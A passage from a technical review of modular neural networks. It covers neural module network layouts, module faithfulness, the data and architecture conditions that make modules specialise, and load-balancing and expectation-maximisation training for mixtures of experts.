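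Without expert layouts, the system answered 69.0% of the questions correctly. Learning to imitate expert layouts first raised accuracy to 78.9%, and further training by trial and error raised it to 83.7%. Without expert layouts, accuracy was close to chance (50%) on yes-or-no questions about whether two objects share a size, colour, material or shape. To answer these, a network has to find two objects separately and then compare them, as in SQOOP. With imitation followed by trial and error, accuracy on these questions was between 83% and 93%. The expert layouts weren't perfect, since imitation alone left colour comparisons at 52.5%, but they gave trial and error a starting point to improve on.

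In *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (2017), Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues measured how many layout labels such a system needs. They used generic modules with nearly identical designs, so a module's structure revealed little about its function. They first trained the layout predictor on a small labelled set, then trained the modules on its predicted layouts, and finally trained both together using only the answers. Accuracy on CLEVR was 88.6% with 9,000 labels and 95.4% with 18,000, close to the 96.9% they achieved with labels for all 700,000 training questions. CLEVR contains about 450,000 different programs, so the predictor can't have memorised the layouts it needed.

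They explain the need for labels as another chicken-and-egg problem. The layout predictor has to find the right layout before the modules have learned to do anything useful, and the modules have to learn from layouts that may not match the question.

Layout labels for some kinds of question also didn't guarantee correct layouts for other kinds. After training only on questions with short layouts, the system got 95.9% of short questions right but only 55.3% of long ones. Many of the layouts it predicted for long questions referred to the right objects but were too short. Johnson and colleagues then retrained the layout predictor on questions of all lengths, using answers but no layout labels, and left the modules unchanged. Accuracy on long questions rose to 77.8%, so much of the failure came from the layouts rather than the modules.

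In another test, the modules caused the failure. CLEVR-CoGenT is a version of CLEVR that tests new combinations of shape and colour. In the training set, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. The test set swaps the two palettes. Accuracy dropped from 96.6% on familiar combinations to 73.7% on new ones. Johnson and colleagues point out that a network trained without red cubes can fit the training data without learning that "red" refers to colour and not to shape. As with the chain in SQOOP, more than one solution fits the training data, but here the solutions differ in what a module does.

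Making the layout soft, with soft routing at every step, can remove the need for layout labels. In *Structure Learning for Neural Module Networks*, Pahuja, Fu and colleagues (2019) built on one such system, Stack-NMN, which stores intermediate results in a stack so that a later module can combine two of them, as in a tree. With hand-designed modules and no layout labels, their implementation got 91.4% on CLEVR.

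Pahuja and colleagues then used training to design the modules as well. Each module was built from units that blend six simple operations on two inputs: the minimum, the maximum, the sum, the product, and keeping only the first or the second input. To keep the network from settling on a few modules too early, the loss initially rewarded even weights over the modules. This reward shrank to zero over 20 passes through the data and then became a penalty, which pushed the network to favor fewer modules. Accuracy with nine modules was 89.9%, 1.5 points below the hand-designed version.

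These results don't show that soft layouts generalise to new combinations, because the CLEVR test questions resemble the training questions. FiLM and MAC scored 97.7% and 98.9% on the same test, higher than any of these modular systems, though both failed on SQOOP's hardest split.

### How finely to divide the modules

Even with the right layout, a designer has to decide how much each module should cover. For example, a network could have one module for each colour, one for all colours, or one for everything. D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021), in *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, supplied the correct layouts so that only this choice varied. They varied it at each of three stages: the image encoder that extracts features, the intermediate modules that the layout connects, and the final classifier.

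The main dataset, VQA-MNIST, contains handwritten digits in five colours, three sizes and three brightness levels, which gives 10 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 450 combinations. The models were trained on some combinations and tested on others. Some questions asked about a single attribute, and others compared the attributes or positions of two digits. All the designs had close to 100% accuracy on familiar combinations, but their accuracy on new ones differed by about 15 points in some cases.

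The best designs had one module per group of related sub-tasks, such as all colours or all sizes. A single module for everything did worst, and a separate module for each sub-task came in between. Grouping mattered most in the image encoder, which most earlier designs had left undivided. Training on ten times as many examples of the same combinations didn't improve accuracy on new combinations, so a lack of data alone doesn't explain why the finely divided networks did worse than the grouped ones.

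One plausible reason is that a shared encoder can mix attributes that often occur together in training. A colour encoder that trains only on colour questions is less likely to encode shape. The results on CLEVR-CoGenT fit this explanation. Dividing the encoder into eight groups raised accuracy on new combinations from 73.2% to 77.3%, with gains on questions about an object's shape (from 40% to 52%) and colour (from 60% to 67%). But accuracy on familiar combinations fell from 98.0% to 94.4%, and even on new combinations the network got worse at judging whether two objects had the same shape.

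D'Amario and colleagues also made SQOOP harder by showing only the two objects in the question, so each object appeared with only one other in training. Tree networks with a single shared Find module got 84% of the new questions right, and those with Residual modules, which have separate weights for each word, got 88.5%. On the original pictures with five objects, both had scored above 99%. So the correct layout isn't enough if the training pictures always show the same objects together.

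The researchers chose the groups by hand from their knowledge of the tasks, and left finding them automatically to future work. In a pilot experiment, their grouped networks generalised less well when the training data also covered a biased set of layouts, so the best grouping may depend on what kind of variety the training data lacks.

### Whether modules do what their names suggest

A module called "find" can contribute to a correct answer without finding anything. Hu and colleagues show a module that should locate a red metal object but also gives weight to the word "right". Because a later module will look to the right of that object, the first one can concentrate on the left half of the picture. Hu and colleagues present this as an advantage of learned parametrization. It may well help accuracy, but it makes the module's output depend on what comes later in the layout.

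*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin et al., 2020) measured how common such behaviour is. It calls a module faithful if its output matches what a person would expect from the module's name. In the first task, the network judged whether a sentence about two photographs was true. For "All the dogs are black", the layout should find the dogs, filter out those that aren't black, and compare the counts before and after filtering. The researchers gave the network the correct layout and words for each module. For 536 examples, they drew boxes around the objects that each module should have selected.

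They measured faithfulness by scoring the overlap between these boxes and the modules' outputs with F1, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none. The highest possible score was 0.89, because the network could only choose from boxes that an object detector proposed. The basic network judged 71.2% of the sentences correctly, but its faithfulness score was 0.11. Even with correct layouts and parametrizations, the network had learned to answer well without learning the intended modules.

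Part of the problem was a powerful counting module with access to the image features. It could find and count objects by itself, so the modules before it received little useful training signal. In one example, the "find" module gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, but the count was still right. A simpler counting module that saw only the boxes and their probabilities raised the score to 0.28.

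The word vectors were another cause, because the network used a pre-trained language and image model in which the vector for "dogs" also contains information from the rest of the sentence. The "find" module could therefore select only the black dogs, leaving nothing for the "filter" module to do. Hiding the other words from each module, and pre-training "find" and "filter" on another dataset with labelled boxes, brought the faithfulness score to 0.47. With these changes, accuracy was 68.7%, 2.5 points below the basic network. Faithfulness also varied with how common an object was, from 0.71 for dogs to 0.05 for safety pins.

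| Network | Accuracy | Faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful counting module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Simpler counting module | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Simpler counting, other words hidden | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Simpler counting, pre-trained modules | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Simpler counting, both measures | 68.7% | 0.47 |

These results cast doubt on weaker evidence for specialisation. Johnson and colleagues had found that swapping one module for another, such as "left" for "right", changed both the answer and the part of the image that mattered most for it. They concluded that their modules performed their intended functions, but a network can pass that test even if "find" performs part of another module's function.

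In Subramanian and colleagues' tests on photographs, faithfulness didn't help networks handle new combinations of modules. They trained networks on short layouts and tested them on longer ones, and in two other tests they held out certain combinations of modules. The least faithful network tended to generalise best. They got the opposite result with questions about paragraphs of text, where they trained a network on questions about maximum values and "greater than", then tested it on minimum values and "less than". Extra training on what some modules should output made the modules more faithful and raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3 out of 100. However, the extra training may also have helped in other ways, so the gain can't be credited to faithfulness alone.

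### Iterated learning with few layout labels

The remaining question is how to push training towards the right layouts without labelling thousands of them. In *Iterated learning for emergent systematicity in VQA*, Vani, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) borrowed an idea from research on language evolution. When people learn an artificial language from a limited number of examples and pass it on to new learners, the language becomes more regular over time, because regular patterns are easier to learn than exceptions. Vani and colleagues treated layouts as sentences in such a language.

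Each cycle of their method starts by training the layout predictor and the modules together on questions and answers, with a few layout labels. The predictor then generates layouts for a large set of questions, using the true layout wherever a label exists. A new, randomly initialized predictor trains on these layouts for a limited number of steps. If training stops early enough, the new predictor learns the regular patterns in the layouts but not the quirks of the old predictor. Finally, a new set of modules trains on the new predictor's layouts, and the next cycle begins.

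They tested this on small pictures of coloured shapes in a three-by-three grid. Training used seven forms of question. Testing used five others, which combined colours, shapes and positions in ways that had not appeared in training, such as "Is a circle above a square?" Iterated learning raised accuracy on the new forms from 60.5% to 85.8% with 20 layout labels, and from 69.2% to 97.1% with 135. There were only 135 different training questions, so in the second case every one had a label. Even then, ordinary training fitted the training data perfectly but failed on almost a third of the new questions.

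The gain was fragile. Each figure comes from three runs, and with 20 labels the results varied widely (a standard deviation of 15 points). With another type of module, the gain was only two to three points. Vani and colleagues also used spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the new predictor's output can change with its input. Without it, accuracy with 20 labels was only 63.0%. When they kept the old modules instead of starting afresh, accuracy was 58.6%, slightly worse than without iterated learning.

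On CLEVR, training new modules in every cycle would have taken too long, so Vani and colleagues kept the old ones. With 100 layout labels, iterated learning reached 96.4% accuracy, compared with the 95.4% that Johnson and colleagues achieved with 18,000. But ordinary training with 100 labels already reached 96.0% with the better of the two module designs, so most of the reduction in labels didn't come from iterated learning. Vani and colleagues had also improved the layout predictor and used the labels throughout training, instead of only at the start.

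Iterated learning made more difference on CLOSURE, which tests seven kinds of new combinations of CLEVR phrases. Average accuracy improved on six of them with both module designs. For example, accuracy on comparing two objects by material rose from 66.0% to 87.3% with the better design. On the remaining kind, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 33.5%. Results on several kinds of question varied by 10 to 20 points between runs, so individual differences are uncertain.

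The method also worked in a preliminary test on GQA, a dataset of real photographs. With 4,000 layout labels, accuracy rose from 45.5% to 48.0%, close to the 48.6% from ordinary training with 943,000 labels. Accuracy was 55.6% when the true layouts were also supplied at test time.

Vani and colleagues report that learning regular layouts without any labels was infeasible because the predictor and the modules are too hard to train together from scratch. Hu and colleagues had reached 96.2% on a similar dataset of coloured shapes without layout labels, but under easier conditions. Some of their modules had built-in functions (for example, the "and" module took the minimum of two heatmaps), and the test questions had the same forms as the training questions.

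## Which tasks, data and resource limits make modules specialise

Without layout labels, which specify how a network should divide its work, specialisation depends partly on the data and on how the builder sizes and connects the modules. Three research groups have studied these conditions in networks small enough to analyse or control closely.

### Keeping irrelevant inputs out of a module

In *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (2023), Jarvis, Klein and colleagues studied linear networks, whose outputs are weighted sums of their inputs, because the training of these networks has an exact mathematical solution.

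In one example, an agent has to find an object. Each object has n_x features with two possible values, such as large or small, square or round, and red or blue. Every combination occurs once, so three features give N = 2³ = 8 objects. The network receives each feature as 1 or −1. It also has one identity input per object, which equals r for that object and 0 for the others. Some outputs are left or right turns, each copying one feature. The rest represent memorised behaviours, each specific to one object. The dataset contains k_x copies of the identity inputs and k_y copies of the object-specific outputs.

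The network can compute a turn from the feature or look it up by the object's identity. Both methods fit the training data, but only the feature helps with new objects.

Jarvis and colleagues define systematicity in terms of rank, here the number of independent examples needed to determine a linear rule for all the others. The full dataset has rank 8, because every object has its own identity input, while the features alone have rank 3. A network generalises systematically if it finds a lower-rank part of the dataset like this and learns it separately from the rest. Three randomly chosen objects are enough to learn the feature part 57% of the time, four are enough 91% of the time, and five are always enough. Three objects fail when two of them are opposite in every feature, such as a large red square and a small blue circle, because the second adds no information.

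The network has one hidden layer and computes W₂W₁x. Training strengthens a set of modes, each of which links a pattern of inputs to a pattern of outputs. After time t, the strength of a mode is

π(t) = (λ/δ) / (1 − (1 − λ/(δπ₀))·exp(−2λt/τ))

Here λ measures how strongly the two patterns go together in the data, δ is the variance of the input pattern, π₀ is the starting strength and τ depends on the learning rate. The strength follows an S-shaped curve up to λ/δ, and modes with a large λ rise first. These datasets have three different values of λ:

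λ₁ = √((k_x·r² + N)(k_y·r² + N)) / N

λ₂ = √((k_x·r² + N)·k_y·r²) / N

λ₃ = √(k_x·k_y)·r² / N

With eight objects and k_x = k_y = r = 1, the values for the three kinds of mode are 9/8, 3/8 and 1/8. The first kind carries the features that determine the turns, and the third distinguishes individual objects, so the network learns the useful features nine times as fast as it memorises objects.

However, the first kind of mode involves object identities as well as features. Its input pattern for colour combines the colour input with the identity inputs of all the objects, because each identity always comes with the same colour in the data. Training from very small weights finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Let a be the weight on the colour input and b the size of the weight on each identity input. This solution minimises a² + 8b² subject to a + b = 1, so a = 8/9 and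 b = 1/9. In general, identities contribute a share of k_x·r²/(N + k_x·r²) to each turn.

This share causes errors on new objects. Suppose the network trains on four of the eight objects, chosen so that their features are uncorrelated. The weight on colour is then 4/5. A new object's identity input is untrained, so the network outputs 0.8 instead of the correct 1. With r = 2, it outputs 0.5. A module that received only the features would output 1.

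Jarvis and colleagues prove that no network without separate modules learns a fully systematic solution on any of these datasets. This standard is strict, since an output of 0.8 fails it but still points the agent in the right direction. The identities' share also shrinks quickly as the number of features grows, to 1/1,025 with ten features and training on all 1,024 objects.

They then divided the network by hand. Using separate modules for the turns and the object-specific outputs is not enough if both modules still receive the identities. According to the paper's equations, this split changes how fast the network learns the turns but leaves the identities' final share at 1/9. (The main text says that the split also stops features from influencing the object-specific outputs, but the appendix's equations contradict this.) The solution is fully systematic only if the turn module has no connection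 to the identities or to the object-specific outputs.

The same problem can occur with natural images. If many of the red things in a dataset are Ferraris, a module meant to recognise red may learn to detect the Ferrari logo instead. It then performs badly at finding a red ball.

Jarvis and colleagues say their result shows that modularity is necessary, but their proof assumes gradient descent without any penalty on the weights. In the eight-object example, a penalty on the absolute size of the weights would favour the systematic solution, whose weights add up to 1, over the mixed one, whose weights add up to 16/9. Jarvis and colleagues suggest exploring sparsity in future work.

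They also tested a non-linear image network on rows of three handwritten digits. The network had to identify each digit and also classify the whole number as one of 1,000 classes, from 0 to 999. With shared layers, its error on the individual digits couldn't reach its minimum until its error on the whole numbers had also dropped. Using two separate sets of layers, each half the size, removed this dependence, and the set trained on single digits had almost no error on new images. Both sets still received the whole image, so only the outputs were split. In the linear theory, such a split doesn't change what the network finally learns. The experiment therefore confirms that shared layers cause interference, but it doesn't test the claim that a module's inputs must also be separate.

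### Two modules with few connections

In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) gave each of two recurrent modules its own input and asked how much the modules could communicate without losing their specialisation. Each module has n neurons, all connected to one another. A fraction p of the n² possible connections from each module to the other is present.

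In one task, each of two modules receives an image of a handwritten digit. The correct answer is one module's digit if both digits are even or both are odd, and the other module's digit otherwise. The network must also report the remaining digit, which keeps the task balanced. An efficient solution is for each module to recognise its own digit and send the other module only a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

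The researchers measured how separate the modules are in structure with a standard score from network science. It compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected if the same connections were placed at random:

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

Q is 0 when the modules are fully connected to each other and approaches 0.5 when they have no connections.

To measure specialisation, they froze the trained network and trained a small additional network to identify each digit from the state of one module. They rescaled its accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. A module's specialisation F_m is its score for the first digit minus its score for the second, and the specialisation of the whole network is

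F = |F_A − F_B| / 2

Suppose the first digit can be decoded from module A with 91% accuracy and the second with 28%. Guessing is right 10% of the time, so the rescaled scores are 0.9 and 0.2, and F_A is their difference, 0.7. If module B has the same scores with the digits swapped, F is also 0.7. If both modules contained only the first digit, F would be 0, so duplicate modules can't score well on F, although they can on mutual information.

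As a check, Béna and Goodman also measured how much worse the network identifies each digit when a module is switched off, and how similar a module's states are for examples that share a digit. All three measures showed the same trend.

With 25 neurons per module, specialisation was weak even at values of Q above 0.4 and rose sharply only near the maximum of 0.5. A Q of 0.4 corresponds to about 69 of the 625 possible connections between the modules in each direction. The rise looks so sudden partly because Q barely changes once connections are rare, increasing only from 0.48 with ten connections to 0.498 with one. The trend was clearer when plotted against p on a logarithmic scale.

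The most specialised networks were also the least accurate. With very few connections, they got only about 60% of answers right, slightly better than chance. One connection could in principle carry the necessary bit, but the networks didn't learn to use it well.

Low specialisation also doesn't prove that a module recognises both digits itself, because it may have received the second digit from the other module. The additional network can't distinguish these cases. The results therefore show which information each module holds, but not always which module computed it.

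### Separable inputs and small modules

Béna and Goodman also found that specialisation decreased when the two digits were equal more often, and that a strong correlation between them prevented it. Each digit then provides a lot of information about the other, so a module trained on one holds information about both. Specialisation increased when they used pictures of letters, with a different set for each module, because what a module learns about one set is less useful for the other.

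When each module received a different digit, specialisation depended mostly on the number of connections between the modules, since a module could learn about the other digit only through them. When both modules received both digits, specialisation was weaker and depended mainly on the number of neurons. The modules specialised when they were too small for one of them to recognise both digits.

Forcing the modules' output through a layer of only five neurons increased specialisation, and so did a shared output layer. Specialisation was lower when each module had its own output and the more confident module supplied the network's answer. Many of these networks came to rely on one module for most decisions, particularly when the modules had many connections. Only the deciding module learned directly from the error, so the feedback loop that causes collapse in routing networks may also be responsible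 here. The other module could still have a distinct job that the measures would miss, such as supplying the parity of its digit.

Specialisation also changed while the network processed a single example. With unchanging pictures and many connections, it dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate and then stayed level. When the pictures had new noise at every step, exchanging information remained useful and specialisation kept falling. In another test, the digits appeared at random times. While only one digit was visible, both modules came to represent it. Once both had appeared, each module first represented its own digit, and then specialisation faded, faster in networks with more connections. A single score taken at the end can therefore miss an earlier division of labour.

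### Which combinations training must cover

Modules also have to work together in combinations that training didn't include. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, asked which training tasks make this possible. They created the tasks with a "teacher" network that has M known modules, and trained a "student" network to imitate it. Each task uses a mixture of up to K modules, which the teacher combines by adding their parameters:

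W(z) = Σ z_m·Θ_m

Here Θ_m contains the parameters of module m, and z_m is how much of that module the task contains. The network with weights W(z) processes the input once, much as in the merging method of Muqeeth and colleagues. The student has the same structure but isn't given z, so it estimates its own mixture for each task from example inputs and answers.

A student can encounter every module during training and still fail on a new combination of them. Suppose there are six modules and each task uses two. If the student trains only on tasks that combine modules 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 5 and 6, it can fail on a task that combines 1 and 6, because no training task connects the first three modules with the last three.

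The cause is the order of the hidden units. Suppose a network sums the outputs of two hidden units, each of which computes max(0, w·x) with its own slope w. Module 1 has slopes 3 and −1, and module 6 has slopes 1 and −2. Combining them correctly means adding the slopes unit by unit, which for x = 1 gives max(0, 3 + 1) + max(0, −1 − 2) = 4. A student could learn modules 4, 5 and 6 with the two units swapped and still get all the training tasks right, since the order of the units doesn't affect the sum of their outputs. But its combination of modules 1 and 6 would give max(0, 3 − 2) + max(0, −1 + 1) = 1. Adding training tasks that combine modules 3 and 4 forces the student to use the same order in every module.

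Schug and colleagues call the two requirements compositional support (every module occurs in at least one training task) and connected support (a chain of overlapping combinations links all the modules). Tasks that share a combination must also use its modules in different relative amounts. If modules 1 and 2 always occurred together in equal amounts, the student could learn their sum as a single module.

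Under these conditions, a student that fits the training tasks perfectly also solves every other mixture of the modules. The proof assumes unlimited examples for each task and a student with as many modules and hidden units as the teacher. The number of training tasks can be small. For pairs of modules, three random tasks per pair are enough, so 15 tasks are enough for the five linked pairs in the example. With 20 modules, 57 tasks would cover more than a million possible combinations.

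The theorem doesn't guarantee specialised modules in the sense used by Mittal and colleagues, because the student recovers the teacher's modules only up to a linear transformation. For example, the student's first module could be the sum of the teacher's modules 1 and 2, and its second the difference between them. The average of the student's two modules is then the teacher's module 1. This student handles new combinations perfectly, but it uses two modules for every task that needs only one of these two teacher modules. Schug and colleagues leave open whether people could interpret modules learned in this way.

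### Tests with missing links and extra modules

In experiments that matched the theory, the student's modules aligned closely with the teacher's when the training tasks were connected, and noticeably less closely when the tasks weren't.

The researchers then trained students on a harder version, in which the teacher generated several layers of a network and each task had a limited number of examples. They compared modular students with two monolithic methods, one that adapts all the weights of a shared network to each task and one that adapts only the last layer. When training had included every module, the modular students did well on new combinations, while the monolithic ones failed. When training had left out a module, the modular students did worse than the monolithic ones. The modular students also generalised poorly when every training task used only one module, as the theory predicts,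 because such tasks never link modules to each other.

Even with good coverage, accuracy fell when a task combined more modules than any training task had. Allowing more steps to estimate the mixture helped only partly. The theorem guarantees success for any number of modules, so the drop must come from imperfect training or limited data.

The student's size had a less consistent effect. A student slightly larger than the teacher learned better, because one of the same size has difficulty fitting the tasks. But when modules were either fully on or off in each task, recovery got noticeably worse once the student had more than twice as many modules or eight times as many hidden units as the teacher. A student with more modules than training tasks could use a separate module for every task and learn nothing about what the tasks share. Extra size did no harm when tasks combined modules in continuously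 varying amounts. The theorem can't explain this, because it covers every student that fits the training tasks, including bad ones that training may never produce.

Experiments in two simulated grid worlds tested whether the conditions matter when the student's structure doesn't match the data. In one, an agent collected coloured objects, and each task combined up to three of eight sets of colour preferences. The modular networks predicted the value of actions better than the monolithic ones on new combinations. Separating the preferences into unconnected groups increased the modular networks' error, even though the number of training combinations was similar. In the other world, goals combined a maze, an object, an action and a quarter of the map. The modular networks did better on new goals, but their performance fell more than that of the monolithic networks when one quarter of the map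 was left out of training.

### How the conditions fit together

| Condition | Applies to | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| The parts of the task vary separately | Data | Handwritten digits and letters |
| Every part occurs, and overlapping combinations link the parts | Data | Teacher networks and two grid worlds |
| Each module receives only what its job requires | Network | Linear networks; digits with separate inputs |
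| Modules have little spare capacity | Network | Digits and teacher networks, with mixed results |

The two conditions on the data are compatible. The parts have to occur together so that the modules learn to work with each other, but the same parts shouldn't always occur together, or a module can't distinguish them. Whether a dataset meets the second condition also depends on what counts as a part. In the hardest split of SQOOP, for example, every object occurs in training, but many never occur on the right-hand side of a question.

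The evidence on capacity is less consistent. Small modules helped in Béna and Goodman's networks, but Schug and colleagues' student networks needed some spare capacity to train well. In the linear networks, limiting the hidden layer would make the network drop its weakest modes, which memorise individual objects. The identities' 1/9 share in the turns would remain because it belongs to the strongest modes, so reducing capacity can't replace choosing the right inputs.

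None of the three studies shows that a router trained jointly with its modules will find the right division. Jarvis and colleagues, like Béna and Goodman, chose what each module received. Schug and colleagues fully optimised the student's mixture for each task before every update to the modules. This avoids the out-of-date estimates that cause problems in ordinary routers, but it takes a lot of computation. They also say they can't guarantee that gradient descent reaches the modular solution. In the synthetic tasks of Mittal and colleagues, the rules were independent of the inputs and the number of modules was right, yet the learned networks still collapsed.

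It is also unclear how far the advantage over monolithic networks extends beyond small models. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025) studies tasks that similarly combine K of M modules, and argues that increasing data and network size can be enough to generalise to new combinations without a modular architecture. If so, how well the training tasks cover the task space may matter more at large scale than whether the network is divided into modules.

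## Training objectives that spread work across modules without labels

Builders often have no task labels and can't choose data that encourages specialisation, but they can still change the training objective or procedure. Some objectives reward only even use of the modules, and others also reward clear choices between them. None of these objectives refers to the tasks, so whether the division of work is useful depends on the ordinary training loss.

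Small networks need such help too. Krishnamurthy, Watkins and Gärtner (2023) report in *Improving Expert Specialization in Mixture of Experts* that the original mixture of experts can be very poor at both using its experts and dividing the task among them, even on handwritten digits.

### The load-balancing loss

Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, trained a language model with 256 experts that ran four of them for each word. To counter collapse, they defined an expert's importance as the sum of its weights over a batch and added the penalty

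w · CV(importance)²

Here w is a constant and CV is the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). The penalty is zero when all experts are equally important.

Two experts with equal importance can still receive different numbers of examples, because one may get a few large weights and the other many small ones. A second penalty of the same form therefore evens out the number of examples per expert. That number is discrete and has no useful gradient, so Shazeer and colleagues replaced it with a smooth estimate. Their router adds random noise to its scores before it picks the top four experts. For each expert, the estimate is the sum, over all examples in the batch, of the probability that the example would reach that expert if the noise on that expert's score were drawn again.

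Without either penalty, the busiest expert received 17.8 times the average load, and the model's perplexity on new text was 39.8. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.) With one or both penalties, the busiest expert received at most 1.47 times the average, and perplexity was 35.6 or 35.7. Varying the penalty strength w from 0.01 to 1 hardly affected perplexity. A balanced model with 32 experts scored 39.7, so the unbalanced model with 256 experts performed about as well as a balanced one with 32. *OLMoE* (2024) calls the unused experts in such a model "dead weights" because they still take up memory.

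Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, simplified the two penalties into one. For N experts it is

α · N · Σ fᵢPᵢ

where fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives expert i. With perfectly even use, every fᵢ and Pᵢ is 1/N and the loss equals α. Fedus and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 down to 0.00001. They chose 0.01, which balanced the load quickly without interfering with the main training loss.

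Only Pᵢ has a gradient, because fᵢ also changes in jumps. With two experts, let p be the probability of expert 1 for a given token. The loss then pushes the token's score for expert 1 down at a rate proportional to

(f₁ − f₂) · p(1 − p)

If expert 1 has 90% of the tokens, every token gets a push towards expert 2. The push is weak for tokens on which the router is already confident, because p(1 − p) is small. The push disappears once the loads are equal.

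### Even use without specialisation

Suppose a batch contains 50 additions and 50 multiplications, and the network has two modules. If the router sends every example to module 1, giving that module a probability of 0.9 each time, the loss is 2α × 0.9 = 1.8α. If it sends the additions to module 1 and the multiplications to module 2, the loss is α, so the loss penalises collapse. But the loss is also α if the router assigns half of each kind to each module at random, or splits the examples by whether the first number is even. In all three of these divisions f₁ equals f₂, so the loss has no gradient that could move the router from a useless division to a useful one.

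Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Taming Sparsely Activated Transformer with Stochastic Experts*, found what looks like a real example. They trained networks with two experts to translate German and Vietnamese into English. When the router assigned whole sentences, the load was split 55% to 45% without a balancing loss and almost evenly with one. In both cases, the router gave the chosen expert an average probability of about 0.60, where 0.5 would mean no preference. When it assigned single tokens, the average was about 0.55. Zuo and colleagues call this "random routing". Networks that assigned inputs at random performed about as well, and none of the networks beat an ordinary one of the same size.

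The low probabilities don't prove that the routing was random, because a router that gave expert 1 a probability of 0.6 for every German sentence and 0.4 for every Vietnamese one would separate the languages perfectly. Counting each expert's sentences by language would have settled the question. The comparison with random assignment is better evidence, since it suggests that the router's division didn't help, whatever it was. This may apply only to very small numbers of experts, because in another test the routed networks overtook an ordinary network that used the same amount of computation once they had more experts.

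Zuo and colleagues then removed the router. At each training step, their network picks two experts per layer at random, trains both on the same batch and penalises any difference between their predictions. This trains the experts to be interchangeable. Across 12 translation tasks with little data, the network scored about two points higher than earlier mixtures of experts on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Some of the gain may come from the penalty itself, because similar penalties improved an ordinary network by more than a point on some of these tasks. Still, the result shows that accuracy can rise when interchangeable experts share the work, so a gain from balancing isn't evidence of specialisation.

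Modules can still specialise when they are used evenly. In a balanced translation model with 2,048 experts, Shazeer and colleagues found one that responded most strongly to the word "a" in phrases such as "plays a critical" and "plays a central". They showed only three experts, which is too few to tell how common such specialisation was.

Balancing can conflict with specialisation if the loss covers too little text at a time. The eight-language experiment by Falke and colleagues had 32 experts, enough for four per language. If each language used its own four equally, N · Σ fᵢPᵢ would be 32 × 4 × (1/4 × 1/4) = 8 within a Thai article, but 1, the value for even use, over a batch with equal amounts of all eight languages. A loss calculated separately for each article therefore penalises perfect specialisation. Falke and colleagues found that strengthening such a loss made expert use more even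 but reduced specialisation. The conflict eased as they balanced over more sequences, up to 64, and the choice between four balancing methods then made little difference.

Hu and colleagues instead penalise experts that process the same token for having similar hidden activations. For activation vectors z₁ and z₂, the penalty is cos²(z₁, z₂), which is zero when the vectors are perpendicular. The token's updates to the two experts' output weights are then perpendicular too, which should help the experts diverge. Combined with a loss that encourages tokens to follow consistent paths through the layers, the penalty reduced perplexity by up to 2.7% compared with load balancing alone.

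But different activations don't guarantee different functions. Suppose expert 1 activates only its first hidden unit on a token, and expert 2 activates only its second. The penalty is zero, but if those two units have the same output weights, the experts produce identical outputs. The penalty also has no effect when only one expert runs per token.

### Storing and revising the assignments

Kirsch, Kunze and Barber (2018), in *Modular Networks*, changed the training procedure and used no balancing penalty. They adapted expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between estimating hidden information and fitting a model to the estimates. Here the hidden information is which module each example should use. Training works as follows:

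1. Assign every training example to a random module and store the assignments.
2. For a batch of examples, draw several alternative modules from the router's probabilities. Score the alternatives and the stored module, and store whichever scores best.
3. Keep all the assignments fixed for many gradient steps, which train the modules on their assigned examples and train the router to predict the assignments.
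4. Go back to step 2.

The score of module a is p(y | x, a) · p(a | x). The first factor is the probability that the network assigns to the right answer y when it uses module a, and the second is the router's probability for a. If these are 0.5 and 0.4 for the stored module and 0.8 and 0.1 for an alternative, the scores are 0.20 and 0.08. The training example keeps its stored module, even though the alternative gives the right answer a higher probability. Including the router's probability in the score keeps the assignments predictable, which matters because the router must choose a module without access to the answer after training.

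The procedure interrupts the feedback loop behind collapse. The random start gives every module a share of the examples, and each module then trains on its share for many steps before the next comparison. Kirsch and colleagues write that taking many steps is essential to avoid collapse, and that collapsed networks fit the data less well.

They don't prove that collapse is impossible. The router proposes the alternative assignments, so if it almost never proposes a module, hardly any examples can move to that module. The method also requires training on the same examples repeatedly. A model trained in a single pass over its text, as some of Shazeer and colleagues' largest models were, would have no stored assignments to revise.

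The first test used points from two clusters. The correct output was the point rotated if it came from one cluster and stretched if it came from the other. With two modules, the error fell to almost zero, the router gave nearly all the probability to a single module for each point, and the network used both modules equally. The test was easy because a point's position showed which cluster it came from and the number of modules matched the number of transformations.

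Kirsch and colleagues then trained small recurrent language models on the Penn Treebank, which has about 0.9 million words. In each round, they drew ten alternatives and took 15 gradient steps. The table shows perplexity on new text after 50,000 steps.

| Training method | 1 of 5 modules | 1 of 15 modules | 3 of 5 modules | 3 of 15 modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation-maximisation | 236.8 | 229.7 | 236.3 | 246.5 |
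| REINFORCE | 240.5 | 240.8 | 267.6 | 274.1 |
| Noisy top-k | 338.3 | 422.6 | – | – |

Networks without routing scored 247.4 with one fixed module and 241.3 with three. Choosing one module from 15 therefore worked better than always running three, and it used a third of the computation in the modules. Some modules specialised in recognisable contexts, such as numbers, the beginnings of sentences and the word "the".

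Choosing three modules from 15 worked less well, possibly because the search was too hard. There are 15³ = 3,375 ways to fill three places from 15 modules but only 5³ = 125 from five, so ten samples cover a much smaller share of the possibilities.

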